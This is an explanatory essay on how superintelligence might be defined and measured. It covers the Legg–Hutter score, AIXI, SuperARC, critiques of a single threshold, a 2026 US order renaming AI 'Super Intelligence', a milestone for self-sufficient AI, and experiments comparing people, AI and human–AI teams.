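| E | The set of all tasks that a computer could simulate, scaled so that the total reward is never more than 1 |
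| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in task μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates task μ (its Kolmogorov complexity) |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the task, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's score |

The real sum has infinitely many tasks, but two are enough to show how it works. One is a guessing game whose shortest program is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8. The other is a maze with a 5-bit program and a weight of 1/32. Programs for real games are far longer. Agent A is good at guessing and poor at mazes, while agent B is perfect at mazes.

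| | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Score** | | **0.119** | **0.106** |

Agent A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119, and agent B's is 0.6/8 + 1.0/32, or about 0.106. Agent A scores higher because the simpler task counts four times as much, even though agent B has the higher ordinary average (0.8 against 0.55).

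Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows the principle will tend to do well if simple tasks count most. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification, which does have a gap, since a principle about which explanation to believe doesn't show which tasks should count most. The best defence of the weights is that infinitely many tasks can't all have the same weight if the total is to be finite, so the weights have to shrink in some order, and from simple to complex is a natural one.

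This weighting has strange results, however. If the shortest program for simulating a hospital is only 100 bits longer than the one for noughts and crosses, running the hospital counts about 10³⁰ times less than playing the game. There are many more complex tasks than simple ones, which partly offsets this in the total, but the score is still a poor guide to how well a system would do any particular job that people care about. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of usefulness in this one. They suggest giving priority to tasks "of current and future human interest". That would make the score more relevant, but somebody would have to decide which tasks qualify.

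The weights also depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for mazes makes mazes simpler. If the program lengths in the example were swapped, agent B would score higher, at about 0.144 to agent A's 0.053. In theory the choice of language matters little for very complex tasks, because a program of fixed length can translate between any two languages. But that program can be long enough to change many of the weights enormously, and Genewein and colleagues accept that this may matter in practice.

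### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter designed before he and Legg developed their score. *Universal Intelligence* traces the measure back to AIXI. No agent can have a higher Legg–Hutter score than AIXI, because the score ranks agents by how well they do what AIXI does best.

AIXI treats every world that a computer could simulate as possibly its own, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and discards any that contradict its observations. If it has pressed a button five times and received a sweet each time, the program for "The button always gives a sweet" is shorter than the one for "The button gives five sweets and then an electric shock". AIXI therefore assigns the second a lower probability but doesn't rule it out. It then works out which plan would produce the most reward on average across the remaining worlds, takes the first step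 of that plan, observes the result and repeats the process.

AIXI decides for itself when to experiment. If there is a second button, AIXI will try it when what it might learn is worth more in the long run than the sweet it gives up. Once it is sure enough about both buttons, it stops experimenting.

AIXI is the best agent only on average. At a roulette wheel that always lands on red, a gambler who bets on red out of superstition will do better than AIXI, at least until AIXI has seen enough spins. At most other wheels, the superstition won't help.

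Nobody can build AIXI, however powerful computers become. It has to consider every possible program, and some programs run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which ones will eventually finish, so AIXI could wait forever for a program's prediction. The same difficulty makes the score impossible to calculate. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a task would require showing that every shorter program fails, including those that are still running.

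Programmers can approximate AIXI by considering only programs up to a certain length and stopping each one after a fixed time. But there are about a million billion 50-bit programs, and each extra bit doubles the number. Genewein and colleagues conclude that straightforward approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. They report that better approximations exist but are still impractical.

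The report compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines without showing how to build one. AIXI sets theoretical limits on how well any agent can perform on average and how little data an agent needs to learn. Nothing in the theory singles out human ability as a point where progress should stop. The report also describes a partial resemblance to current AI. Training a language model to predict vast amounts of text can be seen as a limited version of AIXI's prediction, to which developers then add planning. The report says it is an open question how closely today's AI agents match AIXI's planning, and that arguments of this kind are neither complete nor conclusive.

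AIXI is of little use for judging a product. It begins with no knowledge of the world, so to compare it fairly with a trained chatbot, we would first have to give it the chatbot's training data. Even then, a specialised model could beat it on a particular benchmark, since AIXI's advantage is only guaranteed as the range of tasks becomes very broad. The original theory also can't describe a world with two AIXIs, because each models only worlds a computer can simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this.

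### SuperARC

*Universal Intelligence* says that a definition should ideally be formal, objective and usable as a practical test. The Legg–Hutter score fails the last requirement. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues used related mathematics to build SuperARC, a benchmark that can be run on real systems. They published their method and results in *Nature Communications*.

In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil describes a superintelligence as a system that is "flawless" at picking out the key features of data and at predicting anything that isn't truly random. He adds that a superintelligence is superhuman by definition, so people can't qualify.

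The test depends on compression. Someone could store the first thousand square numbers as a long list or as a program that multiplies each whole number by itself. The program is shorter because it captures the rule, and unlike the list, it can also produce the next number. Zenil sees science the same way: astronomers began with long tables of planetary positions and ended with a few laws that explain them. He thinks tests based on human puzzles, such as ARC-AGI, measure whether a system behaves like a person, which "doesn't necessarily mean it's intelligent".

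The team tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and other language models. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), the models had to predict and generate short sequences, form abstract models of data, and solve inverse problems (working backwards from data to what produced it). They generally produced only "print" solutions, which repeat the original data, like the list of squares. Newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones. The researchers took this as a sign that developers were training their models to do well on human-centred tests without making them more intelligent.

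These results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. King's College London announced them in April 2025, when the study was still a preprint, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Zenil told Nautilus that he had been surprised by how far pure language models had come. He also said that the systems behind recent mathematical proofs combine language models with tools for formal logic, so testing language models alone would not show what those systems can do. His team's own candidate for a better approach was the Block Decomposition Method, which estimates how far data can be compressed. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that this method outperformed the language models on a test case. That result would be more convincing if it had also been found by people who designed neither the method nor the benchmark.

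The test is also less neutral than it seems. No method can find the shortest program for every sequence, so the benchmark has to rely on approximations. For short sequences, the shortest program also depends heavily on the programming language, just as the choice of language changed the winner in the Legg–Hutter example. The next number after 1, 2, 4 might be 8 if each number doubles, or 7 if the gap grows by one each time, and neither rule is simpler in every language.

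*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we can expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such errors alone don't disprove outstanding general intelligence. Success on one type of test doesn't prove it either, since an AI that found the rule behind every sequence might still be bad at settling a strike. Conversely, an AI that outperformed every research field and corporation would fail Zenil's definition if it missed a single predictable sequence. Because he requires flawlessness, his standard is closer to AIXI than to DeepMind's definition.

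SuperARC has a clearer advantage as a way to track progress. Its designers can generate new problems automatically and make them as complex as they like, so a model that masters one level can be given a harder one. Genewein and colleagues think tests of this kind could keep measuring improvement after AI passes human level, where many existing benchmarks stop being informative.

### A fixed scale with no date on it

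A measure that doesn't compare systems with people doesn't change when people get better tools. If somebody could calculate that a system had a Legg–Hutter score of 0.3, that score would mean the same in 2050 as in 2026, provided everyone used the same programming language to calculate it.

But nothing on the scale marks the point at which AI overtakes people. To mark it, researchers would have to score people too, and decide which people to test, what tools they could use and whether they could work as a team. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg–Hutter score to argue that intelligence is a continuum, but they too rely on a human comparison, experts with the technology of 2010, to say roughly where superintelligence begins.

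A higher score also may not bring a change that anyone notices. A model might learn to find the rules behind sequences ten times as long without changing anything in offices or hospitals. Conversely, a small improvement at designing drugs could save thousands of lives but hardly affect the average over all possible tasks. Someone who forecasts that AI will reach a certain score by 2030 would still have to explain what new things it could do at that score.

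## The case against a single threshold

A scale such as the Legg–Hutter score has no mark at which AI overtakes people, and some researchers think it is a mistake to look for one. They give different reasons and suggest different replacements, several of which have their own thresholds.

### Human ability as the wrong target

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that AGI is a misleading goal because human intelligence isn't general. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best chess player ever. He is good compared with other people, but computer programs play far better, and such a program is no longer hard to write. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as moving around and understanding what they see. People rarely notice the tasks they can't do, such as finding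 their way by echo.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. The two sides can both be right, since a person with enough paper could work through a chess program by hand, but one game would take longer than a lifetime.

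Goldfeder and colleagues map definitions of AGI on two axes. The first is whether a system must already be able to do its tasks or need only be able to learn them. The second is the range of tasks that count.

| Range of tasks | A task that would count | A definition with this range | Do or learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | Predicting the output of a pointless program | Legg–Hutter score | Do |
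| Anything important | Modelling a protein too complex for any chemist | Goldfeder and colleagues' own | Learn |
| Anything humans can do | Retelling the plot of a film | Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery | Do |
| Anything important that humans can do | Keeping a company's accounts | OpenAI's charter | Do |

They then ask whether each definition is achievable, uses the word "general" consistently, and gives researchers a way to measure progress. They find the test battery inconsistent because it is described as general but covers only what people can do. They also find that progress toward the goal in OpenAI's charter is hard to measure because the list of tasks keeps growing. They consider the Legg–Hutter goal unachievable, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single method is best for every problem.

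The last criticism is weak. The theorem treats all possible problems as equally likely, whereas the Legg–Hutter score gives more weight to simple ones, and a system can have a score without being good at everything. The complaint about consistency is mostly about the name. If somebody relabelled the battery "human-range AI", every test would still work. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that names matter when they set a field's goal, because researchers who think human intelligence is general may aim only to imitate it. That is a good reason to choose research goals carefully, but it doesn't show that the battery misjudged GPT-5.

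As a replacement, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks beyond human ability. They measure it by how quickly it learns. Suppose one system does 500 office jobs well but needs a year of retraining for the next one, while another starts with no skills and learns any job in a day. The first would score higher on a test of present skill, but the second would score higher on their measure.

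They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited computing power does better at a task if it doesn't have to use that power for other tasks. They would use one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. But they accept that a single product could contain many specialists and send each question to the right one. That product would look like a generalist to its users, so this part of the argument is more about how to build AI than how to recognise superintelligence.

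SAI faces the same choices as other definitions, and it doesn't specify which humans the AI must exceed, what tools they may use, or how fast is fast enough. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined which tasks are useful. Read literally, "any task" also rules out every machine, because it includes noughts and crosses, which humans can already play perfectly. SAI is therefore more convincing as a direction for research than as a test of whether superintelligence has arrived.

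### What "superhuman" leaves out

Goldfeder and colleagues considered another axis for whether a system has inner experience, but left it out because they know of no test for it. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that machines shouldn't be called superhuman at all. She argues that solving problems faster doesn't make a machine more than human, because it still lacks consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence, and that calling it superhuman hides how much these matter.

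At a conference in 2023, Vallor raised this with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had been warning about "superhuman" AI. She shared his concern about unreliable AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, but thought he could make the case for governing it without the word "superhuman".

Vallor also objects to how the goal of AI research has changed. In a passage reposted by the newsletter Naavi, she contrasts the old ambition of building something like a human mind with the goal in OpenAI's charter, which is only better performance at economically valuable work. If intelligence means doing whatever work the market pays for, a machine can become "superhuman" just by doing more of that work than a person does, at a higher average quality.

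Suppose a hospital compares a machine with a night-shift nurse by counting the medicines they give, the charts they complete and the alarms they answer. The machine might win on every count, but the comparison would leave out the hour the nurse spent with a frightened patient, because whoever wrote the list had decided that it wasn't part of the work.

People who use the word "superintelligence" can reply that they mean only performance. A forklift is stronger than any human, and nobody concludes that it is more than human. Bostrom's 1997 definition explicitly does not require consciousness, and a machine without empathy could still be dangerous. This is a good defence of the definitions, but a claim that AI beats people at "nearly all tasks" still depends on somebody having listed the tasks, and such a list can easily omit the ones that are hardest to record.

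### Power and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and argue that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Human biology has changed little since before people had technology, yet people can now alter the planet's climate. Modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with their distant ancestors because of their knowledge and tools.

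On this view, AI is one more tool that increases what people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people, even at forecasting elections. A later essay, *What will be left for us to work on?*, mentions a "co-superintelligence" of humans and AI, which applies the word "superintelligence" to the combination instead of the machine.

Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate what AI can do from how widely people use it, and they expect its use to spread over decades. They reviewed about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A newer tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so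 in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

A technology can also have many users who each use it only a little. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures predate the much stronger systems of 2026, so they are better evidence that user counts can mislead than that adoption is still slow.

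Adoption of AI also changes what the economic definitions measure. Once machines do a job cheaply, it loses much of its economic value, and people move to other work. An AI that could do every job that existed in 2025 might still fall short of the definition in OpenAI's charter in 2040, if people by then earned their living in other ways.

Slow adoption is less reassuring about safety, because an AI could cause serious harm inside the company that built it before its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, and they want to prevent capable systems from gaining too much power. But before a bank lets an AI move its customers' money, somebody has to test what the AI can do. Those tests don't require anyone to decide whether the AI is a superintelligence.

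### Who benefits from a vague word

Aguilera Briones doubts that better AI will end the argument over AGI, because the term combines a description with a value judgement. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts "essentially contested". For example, two people can agree on everything a painter did and still disagree about whether she was a great artist.

Companies can benefit from leaving the definition of AGI open. A firm that says AGI is close may find it easier to raise money, and one that says it is far away may avoid regulation. Aguilera Briones points out that the same firm can say both to different audiences. Governments often adopt definitions they didn't write. If a country bases a law on a foreign laboratory's threshold and the laboratory revises it, the law may cover different systems without a vote in parliament.

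Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for evaluating definitions before anyone applies them to machines. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria, but gives no total score because a total would hide the disagreements. The table shows three of the results.

| What an official would ask | OpenAI's charter | DeepMind levels | Test battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a test that independent people could repeat? | Partial | Partial | High |
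| Does it require breadth that a claimant can't narrow afterwards? | Partial | High | High |
| Is it clear whether the AI must act autonomously? | Partial | High | Partial |
| Is the human or other standard specified? | Partial | Partial | High |
| Will results stay comparable if the rules change? | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Chollet's learning measure gets the same scores as the test battery. The looser definition used to claim that AGI has already arrived gets a partial score for its test and low scores for everything else.

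The procedure also includes an unscored audit, which records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who decides whether a system has met it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change it. OpenAI's charter does badly on this audit because a company with a financial interest wrote it, nobody has the job of certifying a result, and there is no appeal. Aguilera Briones warns that a conflict of interest doesn't make a definition false, and admits to having a professional interest in governments adopting the procedure.

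The scores are debatable, but the questions are useful even to someone who would answer them differently. An official who hears a company announce AGI can ask which definition it used and who checked the result. If the company can't answer, the official learns little about the machine from the announcement.

### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for AI in general. According to the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The order doesn't change the wording of statutes, and agencies can leave earlier regulations and contracts as they are.

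For now, the order takes its definition from an existing law on artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that the law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to serve objectives set by people. A program that recommends films would qualify, so by this definition superintelligence arrived decades ago. The article also gives the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is incompatible with the order's definition.

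The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). That made the deadline 28 November 2026. The proposal must reflect the abilities of "today's frontier systems", which, according to the order, have made previously impossible things possible in science and medicine. It must also recommend whether to replace the existing legal definition of AI. The proposal has no legal force by itself, so the borrowed definition applies until Congress or the president replaces it.

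If the new definition covers only the most advanced systems, agencies will need another name for less advanced ones, such as film recommenders, because the order requires them to stop using "AI". A definition that covers every system can't also describe what is special about the most advanced ones.

On the same day, technology executives signed a separate accord that also uses the new name, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). A company can therefore sign an accord on super intelligence without having built, or claiming to have built, a machine that outperforms anyone.

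The renaming supports Aguilera Briones's point that a choice of words can serve the people who make it. The Hindustan Times says it is meant to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of people wanted stricter limits on the technology and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The renaming also makes public debate harder to follow. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban "artificial superintelligence", while federal agencies use almost the same term for software already in most offices, so voters could reasonably wonder whether the ban would cover their email programs.

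### An AI population that doesn't need people

Ajeya Cotra, whose thresholds of adequacy, parity and supremacy apply to sectors of the economy, has also proposed a milestone for AI as a whole. On Planned Obsolescence, she says she was prompted by the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed but thought it would be more useful to agree on clearer milestones. The milestone she suggests in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) is a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans.

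In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss what AI would need to keep running without people. If a plague killed everyone, the machines would have to run and repair their own power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make new chips. They would also need robots for all the physical work. Cotra chose this milestone partly because an AI that drove humanity extinct before reaching it couldn't keep itself running.

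Whether AI could sustain itself without people is in some ways much easier to check than superintelligence, because nobody has to choose which humans to compare the AI with, by how much it must beat them, or which tools they may use. Researchers could list every step in making chips and electricity and count the people each step still needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like somebody to track that number over time.

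But nobody can run the decisive test, which would be to remove all the people and wait. A count of the essential people could also miss some. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, points out that the workers in Taiwan's chip factories know things about their machines that aren't in any manual. And if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, someone has to be there even if machines do the other 99% well.

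Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. They are forecasting the same thing, so the gap comes from their beliefs about the world. Cotra thinks robots mainly need better "brains", which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their hands, durability and repair costs will take much longer to fix, and remembers that delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't. Both say they would change their minds if robots improved faster or more slowly than they expect, but it is harder to identify evidence that would change someone's mind about what "AGI" means.

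Self-sufficiency isn't a substitute for superintelligence, however. A brilliant AI whose data centre depends on human electricians wouldn't be self-sufficient, while a population of mediocre machines with enough robots might be. Self-sufficiency would also make a poor early warning, since Cotra expects it to come late. Cotra thinks weaker milestones will matter more for policy, such as the point at which AI needs only a few thousand people. At that point, an AI might be able to keep itself going with a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

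### Different lines for different purposes

Laws, treaties and forecasts need a line somewhere, even if it is partly arbitrary. In most American states people can drive at 16, vote at 18 and buy alcohol at 21. Nobody's abilities change overnight on these birthdays, but the police and shopkeepers need to know whom the rules cover. Legislators chose a different age for each activity, so they didn't have to agree on a single definition of adulthood.

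AI rules could work the same way, because people want thresholds for different reasons. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger safety measures should apply early, even if that causes some false alarms, whereas one meant for forecasting should track something researchers can measure over time. A single definition is unlikely to serve both purposes well.

| Purpose | Possible milestone | Main drawback |
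|---|---|---|
| Deciding when an AI needs stronger safeguards | It gives substantial help with a serious cyberattack | Some alarms will be false |
| Following AI's effect on work | The share of working hours in which people use it | It changes long after ability does |
| Judging whether AI could survive without people | The number of people it still depends on | The count may miss someone essential |
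| Comparing research methods | The time an AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task | No particular speed is an obvious threshold |

OpenAI and Anthropic already use capability thresholds in their safety policies, which they can apply without deciding whether a model is AGI. But someone still has to judge whether a model has reached even a specific threshold. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI's own leaders make the final decisions under its policy. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a record of changes, and says it wants independent external review, but it also certifies its own results.

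A specific milestone can also be too narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", whose outcome depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance of happening by 2040. An AI could pass those exams and still be unable to do the job of anyone who had passed them. A machine could also stay just below every threshold in a list of narrow ones, yet be dangerous because it could combine its abilities.

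A single word is also easier to campaign for and negotiate over, and a shared definition spares small countries the expense of writing their own. Aguilera Briones accepts this if each country can examine the definition and refuse later changes. A treaty could keep "superintelligence" in its title, so voters know what it is for, and put the measurable limits in an annex that member countries can revise.

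## Do people still add anything to a stronger AI?

Suppose an AI overtakes the best unaided experts in some field in 2028. If experts who use the AI can't improve on its results, a definition of superintelligence that requires beating experts who use AI gives about the same date as one that requires beating unaided experts. If they can improve on its results until 2045, the two dates are 17 years apart. To measure what people add, researchers have to test the AI alone and people using it on the same tasks. Many of the best-known contests only compare the AI with people who work without it.

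### Chess

People have been playing chess against computers, and alongside them, for long enough to show how the human contribution changed.

| Years | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | World champion Garry Kasparov against IBM's Deep Blue | The program won 3½–2½ |
| 1998 | Kasparov against Veselin Topalov, each using a program | 3–3 |
| 2005 | A freestyle tournament, open to any mix of people and programs | Two American amateurs won with the help of programs |
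| 2005 | Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, against the supercomputer Hydra | Nickel won two games and drew one |
| 2006 | World champion Vladimir Kramnik against a program on a desktop computer | The program won |
| 2017 | The freestyle "Ultimate Challenge" | A program came first, and the best human–computer team came third |
| 2020–2022 | 32nd World Correspondence Championship, where players may use programs | One ordinary win in 120 games |
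| 2022–2025 | 33rd World Correspondence Championship | Ten players shared the title |

For some years after Kasparov's defeat, people could still add a lot. Nickel's match is the closest thing to a direct test, though it was only three games. He had months to think and could consult ordinary chess programs, and he beat a machine stronger than any of them.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd correspondence championship, uses one position to explain what people used to contribute. A 2014 opening book gave only one move, castling. Programs of the time also rated castling highly because it left White a pawn ahead, but the extra pawn was useless, since Black could block the position and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame he could win. The win was too many moves away for the programs to find.

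Edwards says new programs based on neural networks changed this within a few years. In the championship final, he worked out a four-step plan to force an opponent's pawn down the board. One step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is long enough for a player to claim a draw. He tried something else and drew anyway. He thinks such slow manoeuvres may be the main hope people have left.

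Edwards's own championship shows how little room there was for a person to add anything. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), he won two games and drew 14. One of the opponents he beat had blundered, probably through a clerical error, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one more game and failed. In the 1960s, by contrast, Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

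All the finalists could use programs, so the championship never compared a program alone with a person using one. The draws might mean that people no longer improve on the programs' moves, or that chess is a draw when both sides play almost perfectly, which would leave nothing for anyone to add. In both cases, people contribute almost nothing to the result. But the second explanation wouldn't apply to medicine or engineering, where there is usually still room to do better.

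Other evidence about chess is mostly opinion. Kasparov said in 2017 that a person with the right skills and a program could still beat the best programs. Fischer, in *A 30 month tournament*, took the continuing success of certain correspondence players as proof that they did more than copy their programs' moves. The records give him some support. Aleksandr Dronov won three of the nine championships that began between 2007 and 2017, which is unlikely to be luck, though better computers or more free time could partly explain it. In American Chess Magazine (2023), Edwards described his contribution as finding an effective "interface" between human reasoning and computing power. Part of this was learning when to ignore his own preferences, such as his favourite opening with Black, which he gave up because it was too risky.

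A chess program first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, and the human contribution to top-level play became hard to detect sometime between 2017 and 2022. Chess programs therefore met the two definitions about 20 to 25 years apart. Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to face similar pressure within a decade, but his evidence is only from chess.

### A hundred experiments with people, AI and both

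*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, a comparison that the chess championships lack.

On average, people with AI did better than people without it. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the two alone, the people or the AI. Thomas Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

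The average combines cases in which adding the AI usually helped, because people were better than it, with cases in which the AI was better and adding people usually made the results worse. Two of the experiments show this difference with equally accurate AI systems.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

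The reviewers had useful knowledge, but they often made the wrong choice when they and the AI disagreed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, either they or the AI would have been right on about 88% of the reviews. To score 88%, they would have had to choose correctly in every disagreement. On the same assumption, their score of 69% means that they chose correctly in about 60% of disagreements, while always siding with the AI would have been correct in 69% of them. The bird-watchers chose correctly about 86% of the time when only they or only the AI was right. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when a machine gets it wrong.

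Results also depended on the type of task. The losses came from decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list. Teams did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing a text, and MIT Sloan describes these as the area where teams showed the most potential. Someone writing with an AI can keep its good paragraphs and replace the bad ones, but a yes-or-no answer has to be accepted or rejected whole. However, only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the average gain on them was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

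Researchers ran most of these experiments before ChatGPT, with systems that did one narrow task and often gave no reasons. A modern chatbot can explain its answer and reply to objections, which might help people judge the answer or might make the chatbot's mistakes more convincing.

### Doctors with and without a language model

Two randomised trials tested doctors with GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors a set of written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders marked both the reasoning and the final diagnosis without knowing which group each doctor was in.

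The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the same cases, GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. So the doctors hardly benefited from having access to a system that did much better than they did.

This may partly reflect how the doctors used GPT-4, even though it looks like they wasted good advice. The researchers wrote a careful prompt for GPT-4, while the doctors had no special training and could use it as they liked. A doctor who typed in a single question, as if using a search engine, never saw the answer that received the high score.

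In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues repeated the comparison with 92 doctors and a different kind of question. The doctors had to decide what to do next, for example whether to order another scan, instead of naming the disease. This time, doctors who had GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who didn't, and took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

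Neither trial found that doctors improved on GPT-4. In the first they did worse, and in the second they roughly matched it, much like the radiologist who always defers. But the comparison with GPT-4 alone was secondary in both trials and based on few cases. The cases were also written, so someone had already examined the patient, asked the right questions and decided which details to include. That is much of a doctor's work in a clinic, where doctors could add far more.

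### How a weaker partner can help

It may seem that someone who is worse than an AI at a task can only make its answers worse. For numerical estimates that isn't true. Suppose an AI's estimates of house prices are typically wrong by £10,000 and an estate agent's by £20,000. Neither is consistently too high or too low, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they simply take the average of their two estimates, the typical error in thousands of pounds is

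√(10² + 20²) / 2 ≈ 11.2

which is worse than the AI alone. But if they give the AI's estimate a weight of 80% and the agent's 20%, it is

√((0.8 × 10)² + (0.2 × 20)²) ≈ 8.9

which is better. The agent has the same knowledge in both cases. She helps only if somebody knows how much weight to give her.

In general, if *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, the agent can improve on the AI as long as

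*r* < AI's typical error ÷ agent's typical error

Here the person can help if the correlation between her errors and the AI's is below 0.5. If she learned the trade from the same data as the AI, she will tend to make the same mistakes and may have nothing to add.

If the AI improves until its typical error is only £2,000, the agent can still help in theory, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. But the ideal weight for her estimate is then about 1%, and including it reduces the typical error only to about £1,990. Her contribution can stay above zero long after it stops being worth her fee, so a definition that requires people to add nothing at all might be met much later than one that requires them to add nothing worth paying for.

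### Predicting which ventures would succeed

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), tested a combination of this kind. It used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could know the results. Language models compared every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. The human forecasters were 346 managers, whose answers the researchers pooled, and three investors with business degrees, who worked under supervision and without technology.

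The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the final order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The human scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. Combining its ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, which was better than the investor's score but worse than the model's. Combining it with another strong model's ranking gave 0.77, but an improvement that small could be due to chance.

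This fits the meta-analysis, but it is a limited test of teamwork. The investor and the model produced their rankings without interacting, and the researchers then combined the rankings with simple rules instead of working out how much weight each deserved. Csaszar and colleagues say that people who worked with the AI while forecasting might still have improved on its forecasts. They also mention an experiment in which the design of an AI tool affected whether people examined its advice critically or let it decide.

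The choice of score also matters. The managers' pooled ranking had a correlation of only 0.19, mostly because they put mediocre projects in the wrong order. But the five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much money as the five that did best, while the most accurate investor's top five raised 50% as much. Several models did about as well as the managers on this measure. An investor who only wants to find the few big successes could therefore get useful advice from people whose overall rankings are poor.

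### Forecasting world events

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act "against their own self-interest".

At first the evidence on forecasting supported them. Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting competitions, announced in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI could overtake its wider community of users by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

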